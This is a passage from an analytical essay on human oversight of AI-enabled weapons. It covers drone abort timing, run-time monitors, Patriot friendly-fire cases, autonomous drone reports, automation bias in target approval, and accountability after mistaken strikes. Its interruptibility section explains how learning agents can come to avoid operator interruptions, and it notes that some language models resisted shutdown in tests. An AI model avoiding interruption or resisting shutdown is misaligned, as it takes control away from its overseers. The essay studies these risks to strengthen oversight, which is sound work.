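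Barez and colleagues would keep a model's written reasoning for communication and monitoring, and I agree. If a model writes that it plans to ignore a no-strike list, nobody should wait for proof that the text reflects its actual reasoning before acting. But an investigator who uses the text as evidence of why the model recommended a particular truck has to check it, as they would a witness's statement.

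Suppose the headquarters model had also received a note from the previous shift that read "probably military", but its written reasoning mentions the armoured column and not the note. The investigator runs the case 100 times with the note and 100 times without it. The model recommends a strike in 80 of the runs with the note and 20 of the runs without it, so the note was a major cause, which the written reasoning alone would not have revealed. This test works only if the log contains everything the model received and the military can still run the same version. If a company hosts the model and has since replaced it, the investigator cannot check the written reasoning this way, so the contract should require the company to keep old versions available.

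## Whether a person can stop a system in time

The operator of the truck drone has 20 seconds to reverse a decision. Whether that is enough depends on how soon the operator notices the mistake, whether the command reaches the drone, and what the drone can still do when the command arrives.

### The arithmetic of an abort

Suppose the operator keeps watching the video during the final run. After eight seconds the picture is sharp enough to show children and mattresses in the back of the truck. The operator takes five seconds to decide that the attack is wrong and press the abort button. The link takes one second to deliver the command.

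| Seconds into the final run | Event | Metres left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The final run starts | 600 |
| 8 | The operator notices the children | 360 |
| 13 | The operator presses the button | 210 |
| 14 | The drone receives the command | 180 |
| 16 | The drone has turned away | 120 |
| 20 | The drone would have hit the truck | 0 |

The abort works if the times for noticing, deciding, sending and turning add up to less than the length of the run. Here they total 16 seconds (8 + 5 + 1 + 2), so the operator has four seconds to spare.

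That margin is easily lost. At 60 metres per second, the drone would reach the 360-metre point after four seconds. If the operator noticed the children only then and needed the same five seconds to decide, the command would arrive at the moment of impact.

Starting the run farther away would not help much, because the operator can't see the children until the drone is 360 metres from the truck. A better camera that showed them from the start would give the operator eight more seconds. Directive 3000.09 requires procedures for deactivation but sets no deadline, so a programme has to work out its own from figures like these, which should be based on slow operators as well as quick ones.

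### Stopping the drone under jamming

Now suppose that jamming begins 6.7 seconds into the run, when the drone is 400 metres from the truck and the operator has not yet noticed anything. A jammer near the truck can drown out the drone's receiver without affecting the operator's, which may be several kilometres away, so the video might keep arriving. The operator would see the children and press the abort button, but the drone would fly on because the command would not reach it.

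Other mechanisms might still stop the attack.

**Withheld consent** means that the system does not act until a person tells it to. The operator gave consent before the final run, but designers could make the drone turn away at 300 metres unless it had received a new command to continue. An operator who noticed the children at 360 metres and was still deciding what to do could then stop the attack by doing nothing. The drone would also turn away if jamming blocked the new command, but the drawback is that an enemy could protect any truck with a jammer.

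A **flight termination system** is a separate device that ends the flight, for example by cutting the engine or destroying the drone. Test ranges use it on missiles and drones that leave their planned course. It has its own receiver and power supply, so a fault in the main computer can't disable it. It would work here if the jammer missed its frequency, but a wideband jammer would block both receivers.

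If the drone lost all lift at a height of 50 metres, it would fall for about 3.2 seconds and travel another 96 metres before landing. If it was 180 metres from the truck when it began to fall, it would land 84 metres short, possibly with a live warhead, but from 90 metres it could still hit the truck.

If the link is lost, the outcome depends on the drone's **lost-link behaviour** setting. If it is set to "continue", the drone hits the truck. If it is set to "break off", the drone first has to wait briefly, because radio links often drop out for a moment. With a three-second wait, it would start turning 310 metres from the truck. Any wait of up to about 11 seconds would leave it the 60 metres it needs.

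The length of the wait matters more when jamming starts late. If jamming starts at 200 metres, just before the abort command arrives, a drone with a three-second wait starts turning at 110 metres and misses the truck. With a five-second wait, it starts turning at 50 metres, which is too late to miss it. A tester who checked the abort button and the lost-link setting separately could pass both and not find this failure.

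**Limits on time and area** need no radio command, but the truck is inside the permitted area and the drone has minutes left. The limits would help only if the truck had left that area or the drone had strayed. An area limit also depends on the drone's estimate of its own position, which an enemy can distort with false satellite signals.

**Self-deactivation** by a timer or a low battery, as in scattered mines, would act much too late here. It could still protect others if the drone broke off its attack, got lost and came down in a field.

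### Run-time monitors

Engineers can also build a check into the drone itself. In run-time assurance, a simple program monitors a complex one as it runs. If the complex program approaches a limit, the monitor switches control to a simpler, verified controller, which engineers have shown by proof or thorough testing to behave correctly within stated conditions. Lui Sha and colleagues developed a well-known version, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s.

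The US Air Force has used a similar idea in its F-16s since 2014. When an automatic system predicts that the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot has not reacted, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. The system does not need information about why the pilot is flying toward the ground, just as a monitor on the truck drone would not need an explanation of the neural network.

The monitor must act while the simpler controller still has room to reach a safe state. On the truck drone, the simpler controller might only be able to climb away, which takes 60 metres. The monitor might switch to it if the average score over the last five frames falls below 0.80 while the drone is more than 60 metres from the truck. If closer pictures lowered the average to 0.71 at 250 metres, the drone would be clear by 190 metres, with or without a link.

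But if the score stayed at 0.82 or rose as the drone approached, the monitor would do nothing. It can reliably check things that the drone measures, such as height, speed and distance from a hospital marked on the map. Nobody can write an equally simple check for whether a truck is civilian. A second neural network could look for children, but it would also make mistakes, and it might make the same ones as the classifier if both had learned from similar pictures.

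With jamming from 400 metres, the results are as follows.

| Mechanism | What it depends on | Would it stop the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Operator abort | Someone noticing in time, and a working link | No |
| Second consent at 300 metres | The drone treating silence as refusal | Yes |
| Flight termination | A separate radio link and room to fall | Only if the jammer misses its frequency |
| Lost-link behaviour | The setting and the length of the wait | Yes, if set to break off within about 11 seconds |
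| Time and area limits | A clock and a reliable position | No |
| Self-deactivation | A timer or battery | No |
| Run-time monitor | A rule that detects this mistake | Only if the score falls far enough |

Apart from flight termination, every mechanism that could still work depends on a choice someone made before the attack. Castellanos-Jankiewicz similarly argues that once a drone is jammed, only what people put into it before launch remains relevant to liability. An investigator would therefore need a record of who chose the lost-link setting and the monitor's rule, as well as how the button was used.

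### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. The crews had ways to stop the attacks, and jamming had not cut them off from their missiles, but they did not intervene in time.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains the two modes of the Patriot air-defence system. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked with air-defence systems for more than 35 years. In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot does not fire unless an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts it. An operator who is unsure and does nothing therefore lets the system fire in automatic mode but not in semi-automatic mode. The operator can also abort a missile in flight.

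The Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a US system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works lower down, where there are many more aircraft to confuse with missiles. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraqi Scud missiles left too little time for people to control each step of an interception. Hawley's main complaint is that the mode was nearly all-or-nothing, so operators had few points at which they could influence what the system did.

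#### The Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot system's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar.

According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot missile crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The aircraft's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, did not respond, most likely because its power supply had failed. The Patriot system's criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile covered such missiles from all over the world, and the inquiry thought they should have been much narrower. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

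The crew had a minute, three times as long as the truck operator, but they had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they had little information with which to check its label. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their battalion headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio. The inquiry lists this "autonomous" operation as a contributory factor. "Autonomous" here means that the battery was working without its own links to headquarters, not that the software fired by itself. The report says that the crew launched the missile.

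US Central Command found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had fired in perceived self-defence and had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). A control that lets a crew hold fire is of limited use if the crew's training and rules encourage it to fire.

#### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second look before each engagement. According to Hawley, they had batteries put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status, which in effect added a consent step that automatic mode lacked.

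The arrangement failed on 2 April. Radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. The batteries under him were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Its missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

Hawley writes that the tactical director either did not know the batteries' mode or did not remember it under pressure. A safer design would have had separate controls for getting ready and for allowing the system to fire. It would also have shown headquarters which mode each battery was in.

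An Army board later recommended reprimanding the tactical director because he had not terminated the engagement after launch, although the board thought he had enough evidence to do so. Hawley calls this hindsight bias, and an in-flight abort may allow little time. An interceptor averaging 1,000 metres per second would reach a target 15 kilometres away in 15 seconds. Someone who needed the truck operator's 14 seconds to notice, decide and send the command would have one second to spare.

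#### What the reviews recommended

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, described the Patriot's operating protocol as largely automatic and said its operators were trained to trust the software. It considered this approach suitable for heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to Iraq, where the 30-day campaign involved nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles and some 41,000 coalition flights.

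With so many friendly flights, even a very low error rate can make a large share of the warnings false. If the system mistook one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its warnings would be wrong. The truck classifier has the same problem in a district where most trucks are civilian.

The board recommended more operator involvement and control, with changes to software, displays and training. An Army briefing in 2003 had already gone further, recommending that crews operate the system manually, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

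Manual control would have weakened the defence against missiles. The board judged eight of the nine engagements of Iraqi missiles successful and the ninth probably so, and no attacking missile caused damage or loss of life. Restricting automatic fire to missiles would not have protected the two aircraft, because the system had classified both as missiles.

In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) traces the failures to well before the war. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified targets, but operator training did not include this information. Two of the 11 engagements by US units (18 per cent) were of friendly aircraft. The Army's board of inquiry called the Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". Like the Defense Science Board, Hawley's team wanted people to make the final firing decisions, and warned that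 merely accepting the computer's recommendation would not count as effective control.

### Drones with no operator link

Two accounts published in 2026 describe drones that nobody could have stopped by radio after launch. The evidence for one is much stronger than for the other.

The Ukrainian account became public on 10 June 2026, but the attack reportedly happened about two years earlier, near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. 24 Kanal's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів*, which relays reports by New Scientist and Ars Technica, quotes the drone developer Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy. He said ten quadcopters with no link flew to a chosen area in a "Terminator" mode, searched for targets using AI and sent no video. Ukrainian crews then flew ordinary drones over the area and found what he described as a couple of soldiers and one truck.

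Nobody has published footage of the attack, so the account rests on a developer's word and on what crews saw afterwards. It is plausible, but finding dead soldiers in a combat zone does not establish which weapon killed them or whether the software selected them correctly. If the drones had hit a civilian instead, the operators would have found out only from the later flight.

The reports describe the test as a one-off, because Ukrainian rules effectively forbid AI from making the final decision to strike. A major in a Ukrainian drone regiment said his unit does not use fully autonomous drones. However, Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently lost his post as defence minister, told The New York Times that Ukraine had since tested another fully autonomous system in occupied Crimea. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* lists the targets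 as fuel storage and military equipment.

There is much better evidence of the Russian attack in Zaporizhzhia, which killed three people on 6 July 2026. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* summarises a New York Times investigation published on 24 August. Operators had sent the drone towards a petrol station, and its software selected the target in the final part of its flight.

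Several pieces of evidence point to this conclusion:

- Ukrainian air-defence officials detected no radio traffic from the group of roughly six drones, which suggests that they were not sending video to an operator.
- Specialists found no remote-control antennas, which suggests that the drones could not receive commands either.
- The recovered software listed the kinds of objects that the drones had been trained to attack. A drone that was merely flying to fixed coordinates would not need such a list.

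Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its Jetson Orin modules, but this identifies only the hardware. Most of the other evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and specialists, who represent one side in the war. Even so, the wreckage and software are substantial evidence of autonomous targeting.

A run-time monitor might not have protected the people in Zaporizhzhia. It could have made the drone climb over the building it struck and helped it reach the propane tanks it was searching for. Reliable flight makes a weapon safer only if the target is lawful and the attack would not cause excessive civilian harm.

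With no link to use, defenders have had to interfere with what the drones see. Tom's Hardware reports that Zaporizhzhia now has about 240 miles of anti-drone netting, and that people have put plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. Full autonomy remains rare, however, and most systems use autonomy for final guidance, navigation under jamming or avoiding collisions, according to The Cipher Brief.

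### Why a learning system needs more than a switch

The truck classifier stopped learning before delivery, so pressing the abort button does not change how it behaves on the next flight. Stopping a system that still learns from its results can change how it behaves later. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to get more. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) points out that such a program receives less reward if someone cuts a trial short, so it may learn to avoid situations in which people stop it.

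Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong addressed this problem in their 2016 paper *Safely Interruptible Agents*. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) describes their question as how to design agents (programs that choose actions) that "neither seek nor avoid interruptions".

Their definition, as *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) restates it, starts with two policies, or rules for choosing actions. One is the agent's own policy, π. The other is the policy that people impose during an interruption, such as turning back. At time t, the agent follows:

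- the imposed policy with probability I × θ(t)
- its own policy otherwise

I shows whether the situation calls for an interruption, and θ(t) sets how often interruptions take effect. The system is safely interruptible if these interruptions do not prevent it from learning a policy arbitrarily close to the best one for a world without interruptions.

The probability that an interruption takes effect, θ(t), starts below 1 and rises towards 1 over time, so that the agent sometimes experiences what would have happened without the interruption. If θ(t) were 0.9, one interruption in ten would have no effect, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on an armed drone.

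#### What different learning rules do with an interruption

Suppose an unarmed patrol drone is learning in a simulator to choose between two routes. One leads to the entrance of a valley, where flying on is worth 10 points and turning back is worth 2. Operators force the drone to turn back on half its visits. The other route, over the hills, is worth 8 points, and operators never intervene there.

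Two common learning rules value the valley differently:

- **Q-learning** uses the value of the best next action, whether or not the drone took it. It values the valley at 10 and chooses that route.
- **Sarsa** uses the value of the next action that the drone actually took, including any action that operators forced on it. It values the valley at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 and chooses the hills.

Under Sarsa, the drone has learned to avoid the place where operators turn it back, although nobody programmed it to resist. *AI Safety Gridworlds* notes that policy gradient methods, which adjust behaviour directly according to the rewards it brings, are not safely interruptible either. Developers also use such methods to train language models. Some of these algorithms become safely interruptible after a simple modification. Q-learning is safely interruptible only if it keeps exploring the available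 actions.

How operators interrupt the drone also affects what it learns. If they ended the simulated flight at the valley entrance and gave the drone no points, half the visits would be worth 10 and half 0. Q-learning would then value the valley at 5 and also choose the hills. Orseau and Armstrong's solution for Q-learning therefore overrides the agent's action instead of freezing the agent.

*Enter the Matrix* proposes another approach, in which pressing the button stops the real machine and moves the learning program into a simulation. The program continues to receive reward there, so it loses none by being interrupted. For a drone, the log would have to mark where the simulation began, or an investigator might mistake simulated pictures for real ones.

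Suppose a drone fleet retrains every night and its operators abort flights mainly when they see civilians. Leaving the interrupted flights out of the training data would remove many of the examples that could teach the classifier to recognise its mistakes. Engineers could instead keep the pictures for training the classifier but stop the aborts from lowering the score of the software that chooses routes.

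Interruption is even more complicated with groups of machines, because interrupting one can affect what the others learn. If operators often turned back the leading drone, the drone behind it might learn to fly without a leader, even though nobody had ever interrupted the follower.

Some language models have resisted shutdown in tests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends shutdown and override mechanisms that operate outside an agent's reasoning and cannot be tampered with by the agent. On a drone, the abort receiver could act directly on a simple flight controller, so the command would not have to pass through learned software. The document also recommends that operators be able to reverse an agent's actions. A warhead's detonation cannot be reversed, so the abort command has to arrive while the drone still has room to turn.

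## Whether a recorded approval shows human judgment

The approval in the truck drone's log proves only that someone using operator 27's login pressed a button 6.8 seconds after the picture appeared. An investigator can't tell from the approval whether that person searched the picture for civilians or trusted the label, or whether they had already approved 40 trucks that morning without rejecting one.

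Governments rely on recorded approvals when they say that people remain in charge. DefenseScoop reported that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said during the 2026 war against Iran that humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot". In April he added that humans were "always in the loop", according to *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* in The Morung Express. Both statements would be true whether each reviewer spent half an hour or ten seconds on a target.

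### A thousand targets in a day

Central Command claimed to have struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign, according to a fact sheet quoted in New Kerala's *US blitz hits 1,000 Iran military sites* (2026). A day has 86,400 seconds, so that is one target every 86 seconds. Each target could still have received much longer attention, because people can review different targets at the same time:

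time per target = number of reviewers × 86,400 seconds / number of targets

Twenty reviewers working without a break would each have had about 29 minutes per target. The figure of 20 has some basis in research on the Maven Smart System, the American military's main AI targeting software, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). With Maven, 20 people in a US Army corps matched a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 support staff.

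The rate fell after the first day. The later figures come from CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) and from a White House count in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

| Period | Targets struck | Average interval | Time per target with 20 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | More than 1,000 | 86 seconds | 29 minutes |
| First 29 days | More than 11,000 | 3 minutes 48 seconds | 76 minutes |
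| First 38 days | More than 13,000 | 4 minutes 13 seconds | 84 minutes |

The real number of reviewers is not public, and neither is the AI's share of the work. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* credits Maven with helping to make the first day's total ten times what was possible before, but that leaves open how many of the targets the software proposed. Changing the assumptions moves the 29 minutes a long way:

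- If reviewers rejected half of all proposals, they had to examine 2,000 to approve 1,000, which left about 14 minutes for each.
- If three of the 20 had to check every target in turn, each had just under 10 minutes.
- If reviewers had approved 700 of the targets before the war, the remaining 300 left 96 minutes for each.

People probably approved some of the targets before the strikes began. At a briefing on 2 March, General Dan Caine described strikes on "hundreds of pre-planned targets" and months, in some cases years, of planning (Department of War, transcript, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*). The strike rate therefore can't show that people approved the targets without scrutiny. An investigator would need to know when each target was approved and when it was struck.

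An early approval can also go out of date. A Tomahawk missile killed 175 people at a girls' school in Minab, Iran. According to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), the Pentagon's preliminary investigation found that the building had once belonged to the military base next door. A fence had separated the two since sometime between 2013 and 2016, and the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change.

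The error was about ten years old, so officials had plenty of time to correct it before the war, even if Defense One is right that targeting had become too fast for people to check the data. A reviewer might have spotted the fence in two minutes with a recent satellite picture, but could have approved the strike even after studying the old entry for 29 minutes.

### Several approvals, one check

The final approval comes at the end of a long process. According to Defense One, which cites Shashank Joshi of The Economist, intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a list of places that nobody may strike. A specialist matches weapons to targets, a lawyer advises the commander, planners turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff issue orders to units. Schraagen, in *Introduction to Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, also notes that control over targeting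 is spread across several people and stages.

Having several people approve a target can provide independent checks, but it can also lead each person to assume that someone else has done the checking. If the weapons specialist, the lawyer and the commander all start from the same database entry, the log may hold three approvals even though only one person asked whether the building was military. Each approval should therefore state what the person was responsible for checking.

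The person must also be able to refuse. In an opinion article in Deccan Herald, Vidhi Sharma and Sagar Vishnoi call for real veto power and argue that human control requires "more than a signature at the bottom of a briefing document". A reviewer whose commander overrules every rejection has no veto, so the log should record what happened to rejected targets.

### The Lavender allegations

The best-known allegation of rubber-stamping concerns Lavender, software that the Israeli military used in Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew website Local Call published an investigation based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. It reported that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The investigation reported that the military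 knew that about one in ten identifications was wrong.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also think the account of checks lasting only seconds is probably wrong, citing later reporting by The Washington Post. In their view, the way the military used Lavender reflected how much confidence its commanders required before a strike.

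Outsiders can't settle this dispute without the approval records. Their time stamps would show whether 20 seconds was typical or one officer's habit. But if the officer described the check correctly, its content was a bigger problem than its length, because confirming that a target is male can't show whether he is the right man.

If Kahn and colleagues are right, the most important decision may have been setting the required confidence level, which commanders could do once for thousands of people. An investigator could learn more from a log entry showing who chose that level, and why, than from thousands of individual approvals.

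### Language models in the Iran campaign

Several news organisations reported that Maven included Claude, a language model made by the company Anthropic. They described its role differently:

- The Washington Post's account, relayed by The News (2026), relied partly on three people familiar with the system, who said that Maven was providing targets and setting priorities in real time. In The Decoder's summary of the Post's reporting, the system suggested hundreds of targets and supplied precise coordinates.
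- The Wall Street Journal reported that Central Command had used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios", according to Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*.
- Defense One, again relying on Joshi, says that Claude does not directly recommend targets. It describes the model as an add-on that helps coordinate Maven's other parts and makes the system easier to operate.

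These accounts may be compatible. Maven contains several AI models, so it could have suggested hundreds of targets without Claude choosing any of them, and "target identification" could mean anything from picking a building to summarising a file about it. It seems well established that a language model worked inside the targeting system, but no published evidence links its output to any particular strike, including the one on the school. The Arms Control Association reports that critics have blamed targeting errors on over-reliance on AI, but an old database error would explain the known facts about Minab at least as well.

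A model that only summarises can still influence an approval. Suppose it condenses a 40-page file to "Active barracks, high confidence" and leaves out that the newest picture is ten years old. A commander who approves after reading only the summary has relied on the model's account of the evidence. To detect this, an investigator would need the summary and a record of which original documents the commander opened.

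If the military keeps the model, rerunning it could show whether it regularly omits dates. Hours before the strikes, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, although Olson writes that replacing it would take months.

### Experiments on automation bias

Time pressure and one-sided summaries give people reasons to accept a machine's answer too readily. Few experiments have measured how often they do so in military tasks. The largest, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), asked about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy. After five practice rounds, participants completed ten more, with either 10 or 7 seconds to look at each aircraft. They gave an answer, usually received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst, and could then change it. The researchers randomized whether the advice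 was right.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate was 25 per cent among people with a moderate background and 16 per cent among those with the most. Some of these changes corrected mistakes, so the figures measure reliance on AI rather than errors. If background caused the difference, a short introduction to AI could leave an operator more trusting of AI than no training would.

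Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. The results below are from the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice.

| | Cadets | General public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, share of all rounds counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
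| Same, only rounds with wrong AI advice (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Kept their answer when the AI's advice was correct, share of all rounds counted | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice about half as often as the public did. Kahn and colleagues suggest that training may explain this but acknowledge that their data can't prove it. The cadets were also better at the task. They identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52 per cent for the public, who were close to guessing and so had good reason to take advice. The difference in following wrong advice remained, at least in part, after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, so skill alone probably doesn't explain it.

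The last row of the table is less reliable. Kahn and colleagues treat it as evidence of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject good advice because it comes from a machine. They say they analysed only advice that contradicted the participant's first answer. But 702 people each completed five easier rounds, with AI advice in about 45 per cent of them. That would give about 1,580 rounds with AI advice in total, close to the 1,592 the study counts. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the participant was already right and the AI agreed, so there was nothing to change.

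Participants in the experiments committed to an answer before they saw any advice, whereas the truck operator's screen showed "military" and 0.82 from the start. The cadet study also couldn't test whether people overlook things that the software fails to flag, such as civilians in the back of a truck.

Motivation may also affect automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found this bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. Studies of experts doing realistic versions of their own work found much weaker bias or none. Soldiers have more at stake than online workers, but a commander who rewards speed can give them a similar incentive to rush.

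### Training and screen design

Training works better when people see the software fail. In a small laboratory study from 2008, Elin Bahner and colleagues had engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Students who had seen the aid make wrong diagnoses during training later checked it more thoroughly than students who had only been warned about them, but some still followed a wrong diagnosis.

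Screen design can help too. In a 2021 experiment with 199 participants, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that made people think before relying on an AI's advice about food, for example by asking for their own answer first. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with just showing an explanation. Participants liked them least, so an armed force that chose its software based on operators' preferences might reject the safer design.

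For the truck drone, the ground station could first show the picture without the classifier's label and prompt the operator to choose "military", "civilian" or "can't tell", then reveal the label. This would take a few extra seconds, and the log would contain a judgment that the label could not have influenced. An operator in a hurry could avoid making a judgment by pressing "can't tell" every time, but that pattern would be visible in the log.

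### What a useful approval looks like

An approval is evidence that a target is lawful only if the reviewer approves lawful targets more often than unlawful ones. In the mostly civilian district, a truck scoring 0.82 has a 19 per cent chance of being military. The table shows how much an approval should change that chance, assuming that the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the classifier's.

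| Reviewer | Approves military trucks | Approves civilian trucks | Chance that an approved truck is military |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100% | 100% | 19% |
| Rejects 40% at random | 60% | 60% | 19% |
| Checks moderately well | 95% | 40% | 36% |
| Checks extremely well | 95% | 1.2% | 95% |

The second reviewer's approvals are no more reliable than the first's, even though the second reviewer looks strict, rejecting hundreds of trucks in every thousand. The third reviewer uses real judgment, but most of the trucks they approve are still civilian. Showing that a person used judgment therefore doesn't show that the judgment was good enough to justify an attack.

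A log can help distinguish these reviewers if it records four things, although people can game each of them.

**Time spent.** The system can record how long each target was on the screen. Investigators need the individual times because a few long reviews can raise the average. If a reviewer spends 20 seconds on each of 95 targets and 30 minutes on each of the other five, the average is 109 seconds. A reviewer can inflate the individual times by leaving a file open, and a compulsory one-minute wait might not lead to any more review. A short time is not always suspicious, because an expert may recognise a tank at a glance.

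The log can show whether the reviewer enlarged the picture, checked its date or consulted the no-strike list, which would expose an approval based only on a summary. But reviewers who know that supervisors count clicks can open every file without reading it, and whoever assembles the evidence can leave out anything contrary. Requiring the reviewer to enter a fact from the evidence, such as the date of the newest picture, is a better test, as long as the software doesn't fill it in automatically.

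A long run of approvals without a rejection is a warning sign, but a short run means little. If two in every hundred proposals are wrong, and a reviewer catches half of them without rejecting any sound ones, the reviewer has a 61 per cent chance of approving 50 proposals in a row but only a 5 per cent chance of approving 300. Reviewers can make their rejection rate look better by rejecting a few targets at random, and a unit can add absurd proposals to the queue for them to reject.

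Testers can insert proposals they know are wrong and record how many the reviewer approves. Airport security software already does something similar by adding images of fictitious weapons to X-rays of real bags. This method comes closest to measuring how often a reviewer approves civilian trucks as targets. It may also keep reviewers alert, since Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors when the software was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

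A few tests give only a rough estimate of how often a reviewer catches errors. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 inserted errors, the true rate could plausibly be from about 36 to 81 per cent. Testers also have to measure how many sound proposals the reviewer rejects, because someone who rejects everything catches every error. A unit can cheat by making the false targets obvious, warning reviewers before a test, or letting them learn to recognise test files by a formatting detail.

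The greatest danger of testing reviewers with false targets is that a weapon might act on one they approve. The system must automatically stop these targets before they reach anyone who can order a strike, and testers should give them coordinates in the open sea in case that barrier fails. Tests also take reviewers' time. If 50 false targets were added to a day's 1,000 real proposals and each took 29 minutes to review, they would take up about 24 of the 480 hours that 20 reviewers have between them.

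A commander will be tempted to switch the tests off on such a day. The log should record when that happens, because good results from a quiet week don't measure how carefully the same people worked at one target every 86 seconds. It should also record the length of the queue, the hours each reviewer worked and any target rate set by a superior. Otherwise an investigator who found a 20-second approval might blame the reviewer for a pace that a commander had chosen.

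## Whether records lead to anyone being held to account

An investigator can compare a 20-second approval with the pace a commander set only if given both records. Even then, the armed force usually decides whom to punish and what to make public. Investigators had plenty of evidence about two mistaken American strikes in Afghanistan, but the consequences differed greatly between the two cases. AI was not a deciding factor in either strike.

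### Kunduz, 2015

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130U gunship fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders) hospital in Kunduz. MSF counts 42 dead, including 14 of its staff. The crew was looking for a Taliban-held building about 400 metres away that roughly matched the hospital's description.

The military already had a record that should have prevented the attack. According to CENTCOM's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*, the charity had given American officials the hospital's correct coordinates and the military had put them on its no-strike list, but the aircrew could not readily access the list in flight. About a minute before firing, the crew sent the hospital's coordinates to its headquarters, where staff had the list but did not notice the match.

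The gunship opened fire at about 2:08 a.m., and the charity's staff began calling American officials at about 2:19. Their messages passed through several levels of command, and the ground commander did not halt the attack until about 2:38, so nearly two-thirds of it took place after the first warning.

Three generals from outside Afghanistan led the inquiry. Their team interviewed more than 65 witnesses, had full access to classified information and gathered over 3,000 pages of documents. They blamed human errors, compounded by failures of process and equipment. The American commander in Afghanistan concluded that some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement, but he did not conclude that the strike was a war crime, because they had not meant to hit a hospital.

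The inquiry identified 16 service members, one of them a general, whose conduct might warrant discipline. Senior officers chose administrative measures over criminal charges. They removed some people from their posts and used reprimands, counselling and retraining. CENTCOM points out that a reprimand can still limit an officer's career.

The military published a redacted report on 29 April 2016, almost seven months after the attack, and withheld the names. It had given the charity a two-hour verbal briefing the day before, but the charity first read the report when it appeared online. The charity had wanted an investigation by the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, a standing body created under Additional Protocol I, but the commission needed the consent of the governments involved and did not get it.

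### Kabul, 2021

On 29 August 2021 an American drone killed Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker, and nine members of his family, seven of them children. The strike team had watched him for about eight hours and believed he was preparing an attack. The Pentagon at first defended the strike, then admitted the mistake almost three weeks later, after journalists had reconstructed Ahmadi's day.

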